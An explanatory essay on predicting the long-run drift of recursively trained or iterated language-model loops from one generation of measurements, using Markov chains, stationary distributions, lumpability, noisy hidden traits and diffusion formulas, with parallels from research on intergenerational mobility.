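# Predicting the Long-Run Drift of Recursively Trained Models from One Generation of Measurements

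## The question, and the mathematics it needs

Recursive training means training a machine-learning model on data that an earlier model produced. Developers of language models do this on purpose when they generate synthetic training examples or teach a new model from an older one's answers. They also do it by accident, because web text now includes a good deal of model-written material. When each model's output is used to train the next, the process becomes a loop, and changes too small to notice in one round can accumulate over many. Simpler loops arise without any training, whenever one model rewrites a text that another has already rewritten.

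OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and grew again with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The company traced this to a reward signal, meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. It also described a feedback loop in which answers that mention creatures go into the data for later fine-tuning, and the model then mentions creatures more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI did not work out how much of the growth came from the loop and how much from the reward.

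Suppose a developer catches a habit like this early and measures a single generation, meaning one pass round the loop in which a model produces output and the next model reads it or trains on it. Among models whose predecessor lacked the habit, 2% pick it up. After fifty generations, the share of models with the habit could be 64%, 52% or 10%, for example, and this measurement alone isn't enough to determine which. Multiplying 2% by fifty gives 100%, which is wrong.

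Researchers who study how languages change have faced the same problem with people. In iterated learning, each person learns from what the previous person produced, as in the game of telephone. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that such a chain is a Markov process, so one can calculate its long-run behaviour from a single step. For certain idealised Bayesian learners, the chain ends up reflecting the learners' initial preferences. Whether the calculation also works for language models depends first on what passes from one generation to the next.

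### Kinds of loop

In a text chain, only the text changes from one generation to the next, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, such as to rephrase the text without modifying its meaning. They gave the output to a second copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued the chain for 50 generations, recording how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was.

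In a retraining loop, each generation's output becomes training data for the next model. The next model's starting point matters a great deal. In a restarting loop, developers train every generation from the same base model, so only the data carries over. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a restarting loop in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned a copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls, and then had it continue thousands of number sequences. A filter removed every completion that contained anything other than digits, spaces and punctuation. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining completions, had that copy write numbers for the next one, and repeated the step to generation ten. The preference for owls weakened but was still present in the last generation, even though no later generation had trained on any text about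 owls.

In a continuing loop, each generation starts from its predecessor's weights, so weights and data both carry over. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran such a loop with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour a "chosen" answer over a "rejected" one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Traits such as superstitious optimism could grow round after round, in some runs to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when the researchers kept the method but started each round from the initial model's weights.

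This difference matters for forecasting. As long as the prompts, the filter and the amount of data stay fixed, a text chain applies the same model to every text, and a restarting loop applies the same recipe to the same base model. In a continuing loop the learner itself changes, so a developer who measures generation one has measured a different learner from the one being trained at generation ten.

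### States and transitions

The developer must first choose a state, which is the quantity to record at each generation and use to predict its value at the next. It might be a trait score, the frequency of a word, or whether a model has a habit. The sequence of states is a Markov chain if it has the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and not on earlier ones. Most treatments also require these probabilities to stay the same from one generation to the next, and a forecast from one generation of measurements needs this too.

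Text chains satisfy both requirements if the state is the whole text. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out that each step is a separate call to the model, which receives only a fixed prompt and the last sentence. They also tried alternating between two prompts. The rule then changes from step to step, but it becomes fixed again if the state includes the active prompt. A summary of the text, such as its positivity, may not satisfy the requirements, because two equally positive texts may have quite different successors. A hidden state is anything that carries over between generations and affects the future but is missing from the measured state. In a continuing loop, the weights are an obvious candidate.

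If the number of states is finite, the probabilities of moving from each state to every state, including itself, in one generation can be put in a table called the transition matrix. Each row gives the probabilities for one present state and sums to 1. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, estimated such matrices for people. Their participants saw ten examples split between two variants, such as two nonsense names for one object, in a ratio from 5:5 to 10:0, and then made ten choices of their own. Counting the ratios in both directions gives eleven states, from 0:10 to 10:0, and each row lists how often learners who saw one ratio produced each of the eleven.

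Multiplying the probabilities of being in each state by the matrix gives the probabilities for the next generation. Multiplying by the matrix fifty times gives the probabilities for generation fifty. No other step is needed if the Markov property holds and the matrix is right.

### Two states, worked in full

The smallest useful chain has two states: a model has the habit or it lacks it. Say a model whose predecessor lacked the habit acquires it with probability a = 0.02, and a model whose predecessor had it loses it with probability b = 0.01. The transition matrix is then:

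| | Next model lacks it | Next model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Present model lacks it | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Present model has it | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Write p for the probability that the present model has the habit. One can also read p as a share: if the developer ran a great many copies of the loop side by side, it is the fraction of them in which the habit is present. In the next generation that share consists of the models that kept the habit and the ones that have just acquired it:

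next p = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If no model has the habit at the start, the share with it is 2% after one generation and 3.94% after two. The second increase is smaller because slightly fewer models remain to acquire the habit and a few have already lost it. The share reaches 17.5% by generation 10, 52% by generation 50, and 63% by generation 100.

The growth slows because the two flows are approaching balance. They balance exactly where next p equals p, which gives

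p = a/(a + b) = 0.02/0.03, or about 67%.

At that point, one third of the models lack the habit and 2% of those acquire it each generation, while two thirds have it and 1% of those lose it. Both flows equal 0.67% of all models, so the share with the habit stays constant. A stationary distribution is a probability distribution over states that stays the same from one generation to the next. Here it is 67% with the habit and 33% without it.

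How quickly does the chain get there? Subtracting the long-run share from both sides of the formula gives

next distance = (1 − a − b) × present distance

so each generation leaves 97% of the remaining gap. The factor 0.97 is the second eigenvalue of the matrix. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks some particular pattern while keeping its shape. The first eigenvalue of a transition matrix is always 1, and its pattern is the stationary distribution itself.) For the chains of interest the second eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1, and the nearer it is to 1, the longer the influence of the starting point lasts. At 0.97 the distance halves about every 23 generations: from 67 percentage points at the start to 33, then to 17. Bigger matrices have more eigenvalues, and in the late stages the largest one below 1 sets the pace.

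If b is 0, no model ever loses the habit, and having it becomes an absorbing state, one that a chain cannot leave. The formula then gives a/(a + 0), so the share goes to 100%, however small a is. The share rises slowly. The second eigenvalue is 0.98, so its distance from 100% now takes 34 generations to halve, and at generation 50 the share is still only 64%.

| a | b | Share after 1 generation | Share after 50 | Long-run share | Second eigenvalue | Generations to halve the distance |
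|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 2% | 64% | 100% | 0.98 | 34 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2% | 52% | 67% | 0.97 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 67% | 67% | 0.70 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 9% | 67% | 0.997 | 231 |

The end state depends on the ratio of the two flows, and the speed depends on their sum. Multiplying a and b by the same number changes how fast the habit spreads but not its final share, as the rows that end at 67% show. The first three rows are identical after one generation but end at 100%, 67% and 10%. A developer who starts only from models without the habit measures only a. To forecast the long run, the developer must also start from models that have the habit and count how many of their successors lose it. This can take many trials when b is small, since a hundred trials without a loss are quite compatible with b = 0.01.

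Something very similar happened in the human data. Ferdinand and colleagues compared people who tracked marbles from six containers with people who learned two names for one object. They measured the variety in people's choices as entropy, which here runs from 0 bits, when a person always makes the same choice, to 1 bit for an even split. After one generation the two groups looked alike, at 0.50 bits for the marbles and 0.48 for the words, but their stationary distributions had entropies of 0.43 and 0.16 bits. One reason the researchers give is that word learners were much less likely to leave the states in which one variant had taken over completely, which corresponds to a small b in the two-state chain.

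### When there is one end state, and when a chain reaches it

Every finite transition matrix has at least one stationary distribution, but it may have several, and the chain's distribution may not converge to any of them. If the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, it has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it from any starting distribution.

The stationary distribution is unique if the chain has a single recurrent class, which is a set of states that the chain cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. An absorbing state is a recurrent class with one member. Suppose a word fills some of the ten slots in a text, and each generation it gains or loses one slot with equal probability until it fills all ten or none. Both extremes are absorbing, so there are two recurrent classes, and any mixture of the two extremes is stationary. We can't forecast which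 extreme the word will reach, but we can calculate the probability of each from the number of slots it starts with. A word that starts with three slots fills all ten in 30% of runs and dies out in the other 70%, and it takes 21 generations on average to reach one extreme or the other.

To converge to the stationary distribution, the chain must also have no fixed cycle. If a and b were both 1, every model would do the opposite of its predecessor. The even split would be stationary, but a chain that started without the habit would alternate between 0% and 100% forever. The second eigenvalue would be −1, so the difference from the even split would change sign each generation and never shrink. A finite chain with one recurrent class and no fixed cycle approaches the same distribution from every starting point.

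Geng and colleagues note that neither condition is guaranteed for text chains, and their experiments include cycles. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rephrase the sentence "We begin with a prologue." The model replaced "begin" with "start", changed it back at the next step, and kept alternating. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given the same opening sentence, settled into alternating between two other sentences, one in which a story "commences" and one in which a narrative "begins".

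These runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. The chain is then close to a deterministic map, in which the same input text always gives the same output. Such a map can have a fixed point, here a sentence that the model rewrites as itself, and a chain that reaches it stays there. Under sampling, the model draws its words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the text will usually keep changing, but the distribution over texts may settle.

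The share of lineages with a habit can hold steady while each lineage keeps changing. In the two-state example with b = 0.01, a lineage goes without the habit for 50 generations on average, then keeps it for 100 on average, then loses it again, and so on indefinitely. The steady 67% is the share of many lineages that have the habit at any one time, or the share of generations in which a single lineage has it over a very long run. If b is 0, each lineage eventually gains the habit and never loses it.

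The average over many random chains can still follow a deterministic rule, whose fixed point can be calculated. Perez and colleagues did this to locate attractors, the states towards which chains from many starting points move. For each text property, they fitted a straight line, final value = I + s × initial value, across a whole 50-generation chain. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the rule leads to I/(1 − s), which they took as the attractor's position. The two-state formula has the same form for a single generation, with I = a and s = 1 − a − b, so I/(1 − s) is again a/(a + b). But the line describes only the average, and few chains may ever come near it. With two of the Llama models, Perez and colleagues found that the positivity of the texts clustered around two separate values, which a single fixed point cannot represent.

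## Choosing what to measure so that one generation predicts the next

Even with perfect measurements, a one-generation forecast fails if the state omits something that affects later generations, or if the rule for producing each generation from the previous one changes.

Recording everything would avoid the first problem but make the transition probabilities impossible to estimate. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 450 paragraphs fifty times each. Whole paragraphs rarely came back word for word, although single sentences often did. A developer who treated every paragraph as its own state would see most states only once, too few times to estimate where each one leads. In practice, the developer has to group states that share a label, such as all texts with the same positivity score or all models that show a certain habit.

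### Which states can share a label

Only some groupings keep the Markov property. If a grouping meets a condition called lumpability, its labels form a Markov chain whatever mix of states the loop starts from. The condition is that, for any groups A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving to a state in B. The states in A may differ in which particular state of B they tend to reach, because the label does not record that.

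Grouping could work in the human learning experiment by Ferdinand and colleagues, where the ratios 3:7 and 7:3 have the same entropy. A researcher interested only in variety could merge them, along with every other mirror-image pair, if learners treat the two variants alike. But if one nonsense word is easier to remember, people who hear it seven times out of ten may produce only that word more often than people who hear it three times produce only one of the two words. The merged ratios would then have different chances of losing all variety, and the grouping would fail.

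To see how much damage a bad grouping can do, suppose a habit comes in a weak and a strong form, with these probabilities for one generation:

| | Next model lacks it | Next has it weakly | Next has it strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model lacks it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Present model has it weakly | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Present model has it strongly | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 |

The developer's test shows only whether the habit is present. It gives the weak and strong forms the same label, but the weak form disappears in 40% of successors and the strong form in 2%, so the condition fails. A model that has just acquired the habit always has the weak form, so its successor loses the habit 40% of the time. Among models whose habit has already survived one generation, a third have the strong form, and the chance of loss is 27%. After the habit has survived two generations, the chance is 16%.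 The labels are therefore not a Markov chain, because the chance of losing the habit depends on how long the lineage has had it as well as on the current label.

Now suppose the developer finds that 10% of models without the habit acquire it, and that 40% of the successors of these new cases lose it. The two-state formula gives a long-run share of 0.10/0.50, or 20%. If no model has the habit at the start, the two-state forecast is exactly right for the first two generations, at 10% and then 15%. By generation 10, the forecast is 20% but the true share is 33%. The true share reaches 65% in the long run because lineages that reach the strong form seldom leave it.

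A single loss rate of 5.5% does give the correct end state, 0.10/0.155, or 65%. This is the average loss rate in the long run, when ten out of eleven models with the habit have the strong form. But the developer can only measure that average in lineages that have already run for a long time. It also gives the wrong speed, because it implies that the distance to the end state halves every 4 generations, whereas in the full chain it eventually halves every 13.

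Adding a variable to the state corrects the forecast. With a second test that separates weak habits from strong ones, the developer can use the three-state table again and estimate every row in one generation. If no such test exists, the developer could instead use the number of generations since the lineage acquired the habit. This works here because every habit starts weak, but collecting that record takes several generations. A behavioural score for real models may well omit a variable like this, since researchers have found lineages of language models whose behaviour and internal activations diverge.

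### When the rule changes

Even a complete state gives a wrong forecast if the developer changes the loop, because a new filter, base model, training method or reward replaces the transition matrix. For example, measurements made before OpenAI rewarded a playful personality could not have included that reward's effect on the use of the word "goblin".

The effects of one change can also take several generations to appear. *Interpreting Trends in Intergenerational Mobility* (Nybom and Stuhler, 2014) used a model of how income passes from parents to children to show that a single major reform could cause trends in mobility that lasted for generations and often changed direction. A measurement made just after a change may therefore capture the adjustment and miss the rule that eventually holds.

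The amount of training data also matters, even if the recipe stays fixed. Suppose a word appears in one text out of a thousand. A training set of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing the word, while a set of 10,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. If each model learns the word only from its predecessor's texts, a missed word may never return. If a developer measures one generation with the large set and then runs the loop with the small one, the chance of entering this absorbing state rises from negligible to more than a third.

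Developers may also mix human text into every generation's data, and the share of human text can change the end state completely. Say a word appears in 1% of human texts, and each model uses it 1.2 times as often as its training data did. If h is the human share of the data and x is the present model's rate of use, then

next x = 1.2 × [(1 − h)x + h × 1%]

If x starts at 1% and h stays at one half, the rate rises to 1.2% after one generation and levels off at 1.5%. If h instead starts at one half and then halves every generation, the rate is also 1.2% after one generation, so that result can't distinguish the two loops. But in the second loop the rate reaches 5.4% by generation 10 and is still growing by about 20% per generation. (The growth has to stop somewhere below 100%, but this simple formula doesn't include that limit.)

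Measuring the first generation can mislead, because that generation often learns from human text alone. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.2% in that generation, as in the same example, the factor of 1.2 may not apply when a model learns from model-written text. Model text could be more uniform, for instance, and give the next model a clearer pattern to copy. A measurement that starts one generation later, from model text, is a better guide to the loop.

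If the rule changes in a known way, the developer can again add a variable. In the example with human text, the pair (x, h) follows one constant rule, which updates x with the formula above and then halves h. Neither x nor its history is enough without h. For loops that alternate between steps, treating a full cycle as one generation also gives a constant rule. Geng and colleagues did this for round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English sentence into another language and then back. The two translations follow different rules, but the product of their matrices is a single constant matrix from English sentences to English sentences.

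Adding the generation number to the state never helps prediction. It gives any process a constant rule, but only because the rule can then include a separate matrix for each generation, and measuring generation one determines only the first of these matrices. An added variable is useful when the developer can observe it, knows how it will change, and has measured the loop at the values it will take.

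### A hidden trait measured with noise

Often the missing part of the state is the trait itself, because the developer sees it only through an imperfect test. Suppose each model has a hidden trait e, and a test gives it a score y that depends partly on the trait and partly on chance. Scale both to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write

y = ρe + u

next e = λe + v

where u is the chance part of the score, v is the random change in the trait during one generation, and both are independent of everything that came before. Then λ is the correlation between the trait in a model and in its successor. The square of ρ is the reliability of the score, the fraction of its variance that comes from the trait. Stuhler (2012), in *Mobility Across Multiple Generations*, used these equations for families, with income as the score and human capital, meaning skills and knowledge, as the trait.

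The scores of two models m generations apart have correlation ρ²λ^m. They are correlated only through the trait, whose own correlation over m generations is λ^m. Observing the trait through a score multiplies this by ρ once for each model.

With λ = 0.8 and a reliability of 0.6, the one-generation correlation is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A developer who took the score for the whole state would raise 0.48 to higher powers:

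| Generations apart | Forecast, 0.48^m | True value, 0.6 × 0.8^m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.384 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.064 |

After five generations, the actual correlation is almost eight times the forecast. Noise lowers the actual correlation only at the first and last measurements, but the forecast counts the noise again in every generation. The chain's eigenvalue is 0.8, meaning that its correlation with its starting point is multiplied by 0.8 each generation, but the developer has mistaken this factor for 0.48.

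The forecast of the end state can also be wrong. Suppose many lineages now average 50 on an unscaled version of the score, and the long-run average is 0. With λ = 0.8, the next generation averages 40. Noise lowers the slope of a straight line fitted to the pairs of scores to 0.48. The line passes through the point (50, 40), so its equation is next = 16 + 0.48 × present. The formula I/(1 − s) then puts the attractor at 16/0.52, or about 31, instead of 0.

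A correlation of 0.48 cannot reveal the problem. It fits a perfectly reliable score with λ = 0.48, and it fits a score with reliability 0.5 and λ = 0.96, for which the correlation after five generations is 0.41. A second generation separates the two: dividing the two-generation correlation by the one-generation correlation gives λ, here 0.384/0.48 = 0.8. (A two-step consistency test relies on the same comparison.)

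Testing the same model twice can recover λ without going beyond one generation, but only if all of u is test noise. In that case, two scores of the same model will correlate at 0.6, and 0.48/0.6 gives the right λ. But some of u may be a real feature of the model that its successor does not inherit, such as a quirk from the random order of its training data. Both tests would pick up the quirk, so the scores might correlate at 0.8, and the developer would compute λ as 0.6. Stuhler (2025), in *Multigenerational Inequality*, makes the same distinction for families. Income may be an accurate measure of a person's status even if parents pass on human capital and not income itself.

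Even without noise, one generation may predict later ones poorly if the score combines several traits. In one of Stuhler's examples, a trait with λ = 0.9 accounts for 30% of the variance in the score, and a trait with λ = 0.5 accounts for the other 70%. The correlation across one generation is 0.62. Raising it to the fifth power gives a prediction of 0.09 after five generations, but the true correlation is 0.20. The more persistent trait produces 44% of the resemblance between neighbouring generations and 89% of the resemblance five generations apart. A developer who averages several habits into a single score may therefore overlook the one that will matter most in later generations.

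All these errors make the past seem to fade faster than it does, but Stuhler also found a case where it seems to fade more slowly. This happens when each score directly affects the next and a hidden trait that also raises the score fades faster than that direct effect. The trait then adds a lot to the resemblance after one generation and very little after several. If the direct effect is 0.6, the trait's λ is 0.2, and the trait's own contribution to the variance of the score is 0.3, the one-generation correlation is 0.67. The forecast for five generations is 0.13, but the true value is 0.09. A forecast from an incomplete state can therefore be too high or too low.

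### What happened with human families

Social scientists made such forecasts for decades before they could check them, because they usually had records of only parents and children. One estimate for the United States put the income elasticity between generations at 0.47, meaning that a 1% difference in parents' incomes went with a 0.47% difference in their children's. Squaring this figure led to the forecast that 22% of the income gap between a rich and a poor family would reach the grandchildren. The economists Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes argued in 1986 that almost all the earnings advantages of ancestors disappear in three generations.

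Stuhler named this reasoning the "iterated regression fallacy" and noted that Francis Galton, who introduced the idea of regression toward the mean, had made the same mistake. A regression of children's incomes on parents' incomes leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the parents' incomes. Squaring the coefficient is valid only if those errors are also uncorrelated with the grandparents' incomes, which the regression does not guarantee.

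Lindahl, Palme and colleagues (2015), in *Long-Term Intergenerational Persistence of Human Capital*, were able to check. Their data began with a 1938 survey of all third-grade pupils in and around the Swedish city of Malmö, and they added the pupils' parents, children and grandchildren. The result was 901 families with education records in four generations, and earnings records for three generations of men. They multiplied the regression coefficients for neighbouring generations and compared the product with the coefficient they measured directly:

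| Outcome | Generations apart | Product of one-generation coefficients | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 2 | 0.171 | 0.375 |
| Years of schooling | 3 | 0.050 | 0.145 |
| Earnings | 2 | 0.108 | 0.184 |

The two schooling results are statistically significant, while the earnings gap could plausibly be chance. The more likely cause of the schooling results is that years of schooling are an incomplete state, meaning they omit something about one generation that affects the next. A changing rule is a less likely cause. Average schooling in Sweden rose from seven years to almost thirteen over the period, but the researchers used the coefficient measured at each step, which already allows the rule to differ between generations.

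According to Stuhler's review, most later studies found the same pattern, in countries from Norway to China and for outcomes including wealth. Researchers still disagree about what is missing. Lindahl and colleagues attribute the extra persistence to "dynastic human capital", the influence of relatives beyond the parents. If grandparents do affect their grandchildren directly, the state has to include two generations.

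Predicting children's outcomes from both parents and grandparents is a poor test of this, because grandparents will seem to matter whenever persistence exceeds the forecast, for whatever reason. In the example with λ = 0.8 and reliability 0.6, a regression on the last two scores gives the older score a weight of 0.20, even though the older model has influence only through its successor's trait. The older score improves the prediction only because it adds noisy information about that trait.

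Braun and Stuhler (2015), in *The Transmission of Inequality Across Multiple Generations*, examined three German samples. In two of them, the apparent effect of grandfathers fell close to zero once they added the mother's education, which largely restored the Markov property. In the third, the effect remained, so they tested whether it was weaker for grandchildren whose grandfather had died before their birth or in the Second World War. They found no sign that it was, though the war deaths were too few for a firm conclusion. Other researchers typically find that the grandparent effect shrinks but stays positive when they add more facts about the parents. This could mean that grandparents have a real influence or that relevant facts about the parents are still missing.

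Braun and Stuhler also compared forecasts directly by fitting each model to three generations and predicting the correlation in schooling across four. The observed correlation was 0.164. The hidden-trait model predicted 0.144, a model with direct grandparent effects predicted 0.112, and multiplying the parent–child correlations gave a value well below the observed one. This is good evidence that a simple hidden state can greatly improve a forecast, although it comes from one fairly small sample and the model needed three generations of data to fit.

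They also noticed that the choice of lineages can distort a forecast. People with several children had less schooling on average than people with one child or none, and resembled their own parents more closely. A forecast for great-grandchildren that uses data on all parents and children includes many lineages that have no great-grandchildren. Where they had enough data, they therefore used the same complete lineages at every step. A developer who continues only some models faces the same problem if the measured generation includes the discarded ones.

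Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the hidden rule is constant. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued that underlying status persists at a rate of about 0.75 per generation in all societies and periods. Braun and Stuhler agreed that hidden persistence exceeds the observed parent–child correlation, but their estimates ranged from 0.49 to 0.70. On the same measure of schooling, the rate was more than 40% higher in one group of German families than in another.

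Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, then used a database of 422,374 people with rarer English surnames to compare relatives as distant as fourth cousins. For measures such as occupation, house value and literacy, each further step in the family tree multiplied the correlation by about 0.79. Clark concluded that this rate had not changed between 1600 and 2022, despite mass schooling, and that the pattern matched genetic inheritance combined with a strong tendency to marry people of similar status.

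Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* and rejected both conclusions. Families pass on wealth, knowledge and neighbourhoods along with genes, and Clark's equations cannot separate the effects of these from the effects of genes. Parent–child correlations in the data generally fell over time. Benning and colleagues also found that the same people appeared in many pairs. For one measure, 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins came from only 1,878 individuals. When they used one pair per surname, the correlations between distant cousins rose sharply. Clark replied in *Hereditarian Fallacies?* (2025) with further evidence for direct genetic inheritance and against cultural transmission.

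A forecast can ignore whether genes or wealth carry status forward, provided that the rate, λ, is right and stays constant. The falling parent–child correlations do not show whether λ has changed, because they equal ρ²λ, which also falls if outcomes become a poorer guide to underlying status. The repeated use of the same people is a more serious problem for Clark's claim, since the estimate of 0.79 depends on how the correlations decline from close relatives to distant ones. The differences between German cohorts also count against a universal constant, though Braun and Stuhler's test assumed that schooling was an equally good guide to status in each cohort.

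## Measuring one generation and solving for the long run

After choosing a state, the developer picks starting states across the whole range, runs many independent single generations from each, estimates the rule that links one generation to the next, and solves that rule for its end state. The starting states need to cover the whole range because later calculations cannot make up for states the developer never tried.

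### Where to start

A loop may move into states that are rare in human data. Suppose a model's rewrites become steadily more cheerful. A random sample of human writing would contain few extremely cheerful texts, but the long run depends mostly on how the model rewrites them. Perez and colleagues picked 20 starting texts to cover the range of each property they measured, and repeated the experiment with 100 texts as a check. In a retraining loop, the developer can set the starting state through the data, for instance by building training sets in which 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the examples show the habit.

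Texts with the same label can have different successors, so it is safer to include several kinds of text at each level, some written by models.

Gaps in the range can also mislead. In *Inductive evolution*, a PhD thesis on how learning changes language, Ferdinand (2015) describes an experiment in which people watched ten blue and orange marbles drawn from a bag and then produced ten draws of their own. The data covered all eleven ratios of blue to orange, so Ferdinand could calculate what the same people would have produced from other mixes of starting ratios. Of the three mixes Ferdinand compared, the one with only 2:8, 5:5 and 8:2, which a typical psychology experiment might use, gave the worst picture of the long run. The untested ratios in between may lead to other states with unexpectedly high or low probability, which can't be seen from the tested rows.

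Each run should be independent. In a text chain, a separate call to the model is enough, but a retraining loop requires a separate training run, because a hundred outputs from one trained model all share the chance quirks of that model.

The alternative is to run a few chains and record which states they visit. Ferdinand suggests that starting from every state may use participants more efficiently when there are few states, and that running chains may be better when there are many, but leaves the question open. A chain spends its time in the states that matter for the long run, but its starting state may influence it for many generations.

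### Estimating a transition matrix

If the state has only a few possible values, the developer can simply count. Let n_ij be the number of runs that started in state i and ended in state j, and n_i the number of all runs that started in i. The estimated transition probability is

P_ij = n_ij / n_i

The stationary distribution is a list of probabilities π_1 to π_k, one for each of the k states, that sum to 1 and satisfy

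π_j = π_1 P_1j + π_2 P_2j + … + π_k P_kj

for every state j. In matrix notation this is πP = π. Mathematicians call π the leading left eigenvector of the matrix, "left" because it stands to the left of P.

The habit with a weak and a strong form makes a small example. Write x, y and z for the long-run shares of models that lack the habit, have it weakly and have it strongly. The probabilities in the earlier table give

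y = 0.10x + 0.40y, which gives x = 6y

z = 0.20y + 0.98z, which gives z = 10y

The shares sum to 1, so y is 1/17. In the long run, 35% of models lack the habit, 6% have it weakly and 59% have it strongly. The last two shares add up to the 65% given earlier. Software solves larger matrices in the same way. Repeatedly multiplying any starting distribution by the matrix until the distribution stops changing also works, provided the chain converges, and shows how the shares change in each generation.

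*Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains* (2017) describes the eigenvector method, repeated multiplication, and a simpler estimate, which is the share of time an observed chain spends in each state. The simpler estimate is no use after a one-generation experiment because the developer chose how often each starting state occurred.

For a single long chain, solving the matrix for π gives almost the same answer as counting how often the chain visits each state. The chain enters each state as often as it leaves it, give or take one, so the observed frequencies already satisfy the equations for π almost exactly. This helps to explain a disappointing result from Geng and colleagues. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences for 500 steps each and estimated a matrix from the first half of each chain. Sentences that came up at least five times got their own states, and all the others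 shared one. The researchers then compared the matrix's stationary distribution with the second half of the chain. Across three collections of text, the stationary distribution put 31% to 41% of the probability in the wrong states, compared with 25% to 33% for the plain frequencies from the first half. The two estimates would have been nearly the same if the researchers had not added one half to every count before solving. Their comparison is therefore a poor test of matrices that developers build from chosen starting states.

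A table becomes impractical when there are thousands of states. *Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for such cases that needs only a fixed set of recorded transitions, even if the procedure that produced them is unknown. For each recorded state, the method estimates a correction ratio, which is the state's long-run frequency divided by its frequency in the data, and uses these ratios to reweight the data. Because it only reweights recorded states, the method cannot account for regions missing from the data.

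### Fitting a line

If the state is a number, such as a positivity score, the developer can fit a straight line to the pairs of values:

next = I + s × current

Ordinary least squares gives the slope s as the covariance of the current and next values divided by the variance of the current values. The intercept I is the mean next value minus s times the mean current value. The fixed point is again I/(1 − s), and after t generations the average distance from it is s^t times the starting distance.

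Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. Their slopes cover fifty generations, so a developer must convert between the two scales before comparing them with one-generation slopes. If each generation follows the same line with a slope of 0.97, the slope over fifty generations is 0.97^50, or 0.22. A pull of 3% per generation therefore gives an attractor strength of 0.78 over fifty generations.

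Fitting a line requires estimating only two numbers, while an eleven-state matrix has 110 free probabilities. The developer can also pool the runs from all starting states to fit the line, so far fewer models need to be trained. But a linear fit assumes that the slope is the same everywhere, and it cannot represent chains that split into two groups.

### Using the mean and the variance of the change

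When the state changes only a little in each generation, the developer can forecast the spread of the chains as well as their average. Let x be the current state. From repeated runs at each of many values of x, estimate

m(x) = the mean of (next − x)

v(x) = the variance of (next − x)

and draw a smooth curve through each set of estimates. Let π(x) now be the stationary density, a curve whose area between any two values is the long-run probability of finding the chain between them. The diffusion formula for this density is

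π(x) = [C / v(x)] × exp( 2 ∫ m(u)/v(u) du ), with the integral running from c to x

Here exp is the exponential function, u is the variable of integration, c is any fixed point inside the range, and C is the constant that makes the total area equal 1.

The formula comes from balancing two flows of probability, much as in the two-state chain. The mean change carries probability past the point x at the rate m(x)π(x). Random changes carry it past x at a rate of minus one half times the slope of v(x)π(x), because more chains leave a crowded region than enter it. If no probability can leave through the ends of the range, the two flows must cancel at every point in the long run. Setting their sum to zero and solving for π(x) gives the formula.

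Take a word that has two variants, and let x be the share of uses that go to one of them. Each model produces N uses. For each one it copies a random use from its predecessor, except that with probability r it picks a variant by tossing a fair coin. The mean change is m(x) = r(½ − x), and the variance is approximately v(x) = x(1 − x)/N. The formula then gives

π(x) = C × [x(1 − x)]^(Nr − 1)

For r = 0.02, the results are:

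| Uses per generation (N) | Exponent (Nr − 1) | Shape of the density | Long-run chance that one variant has over 90% of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.6 | Peaks at both ends | 48% |
| 50 | 0 | Flat | 20% |
| 200 | 3 | One peak in the middle | 0.5% |

The mean change is the same in all three rows, so a line fitted to any of them would be next = 0.01 + 0.98 × current, with its fixed point at an even split. Only the variance differs, and it determines whether a typical chain uses both variants or almost always the same one.

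If r is 0, the density becomes C/[x(1 − x)]. The area under that curve is infinite for any positive C, so there is no stationary density, and the chain ends in an absorbing state. In *Neutral Evolution*, a review of random copying as a model of language change, Blythe (2011) explains that all variants but one eventually die out in this case, but several can coexist if copying keeps introducing changes. Blythe also shows that many different assumptions about memory, age and contact between speakers lead to the same diffusion equation, apart from the unit of time. A developer who has measured m(x) and v(x) may therefore not need to know the details of the copying.

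The diffusion formula suits a finely graded state that moves slowly, but it fails when the state can jump far in a single generation. If a learner can go from an even split to complete uniformity in one step, m(x) and v(x) leave out too much about where chains land. A matrix handles such jumps and is the best choice when there are perhaps a dozen states and enough runs for each. When runs are scarce, the developer may only be able to fit a line, which is adequate if only the average matters and a plot of the data shows no sign of splitting into groups.

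### The words and marbles experiment

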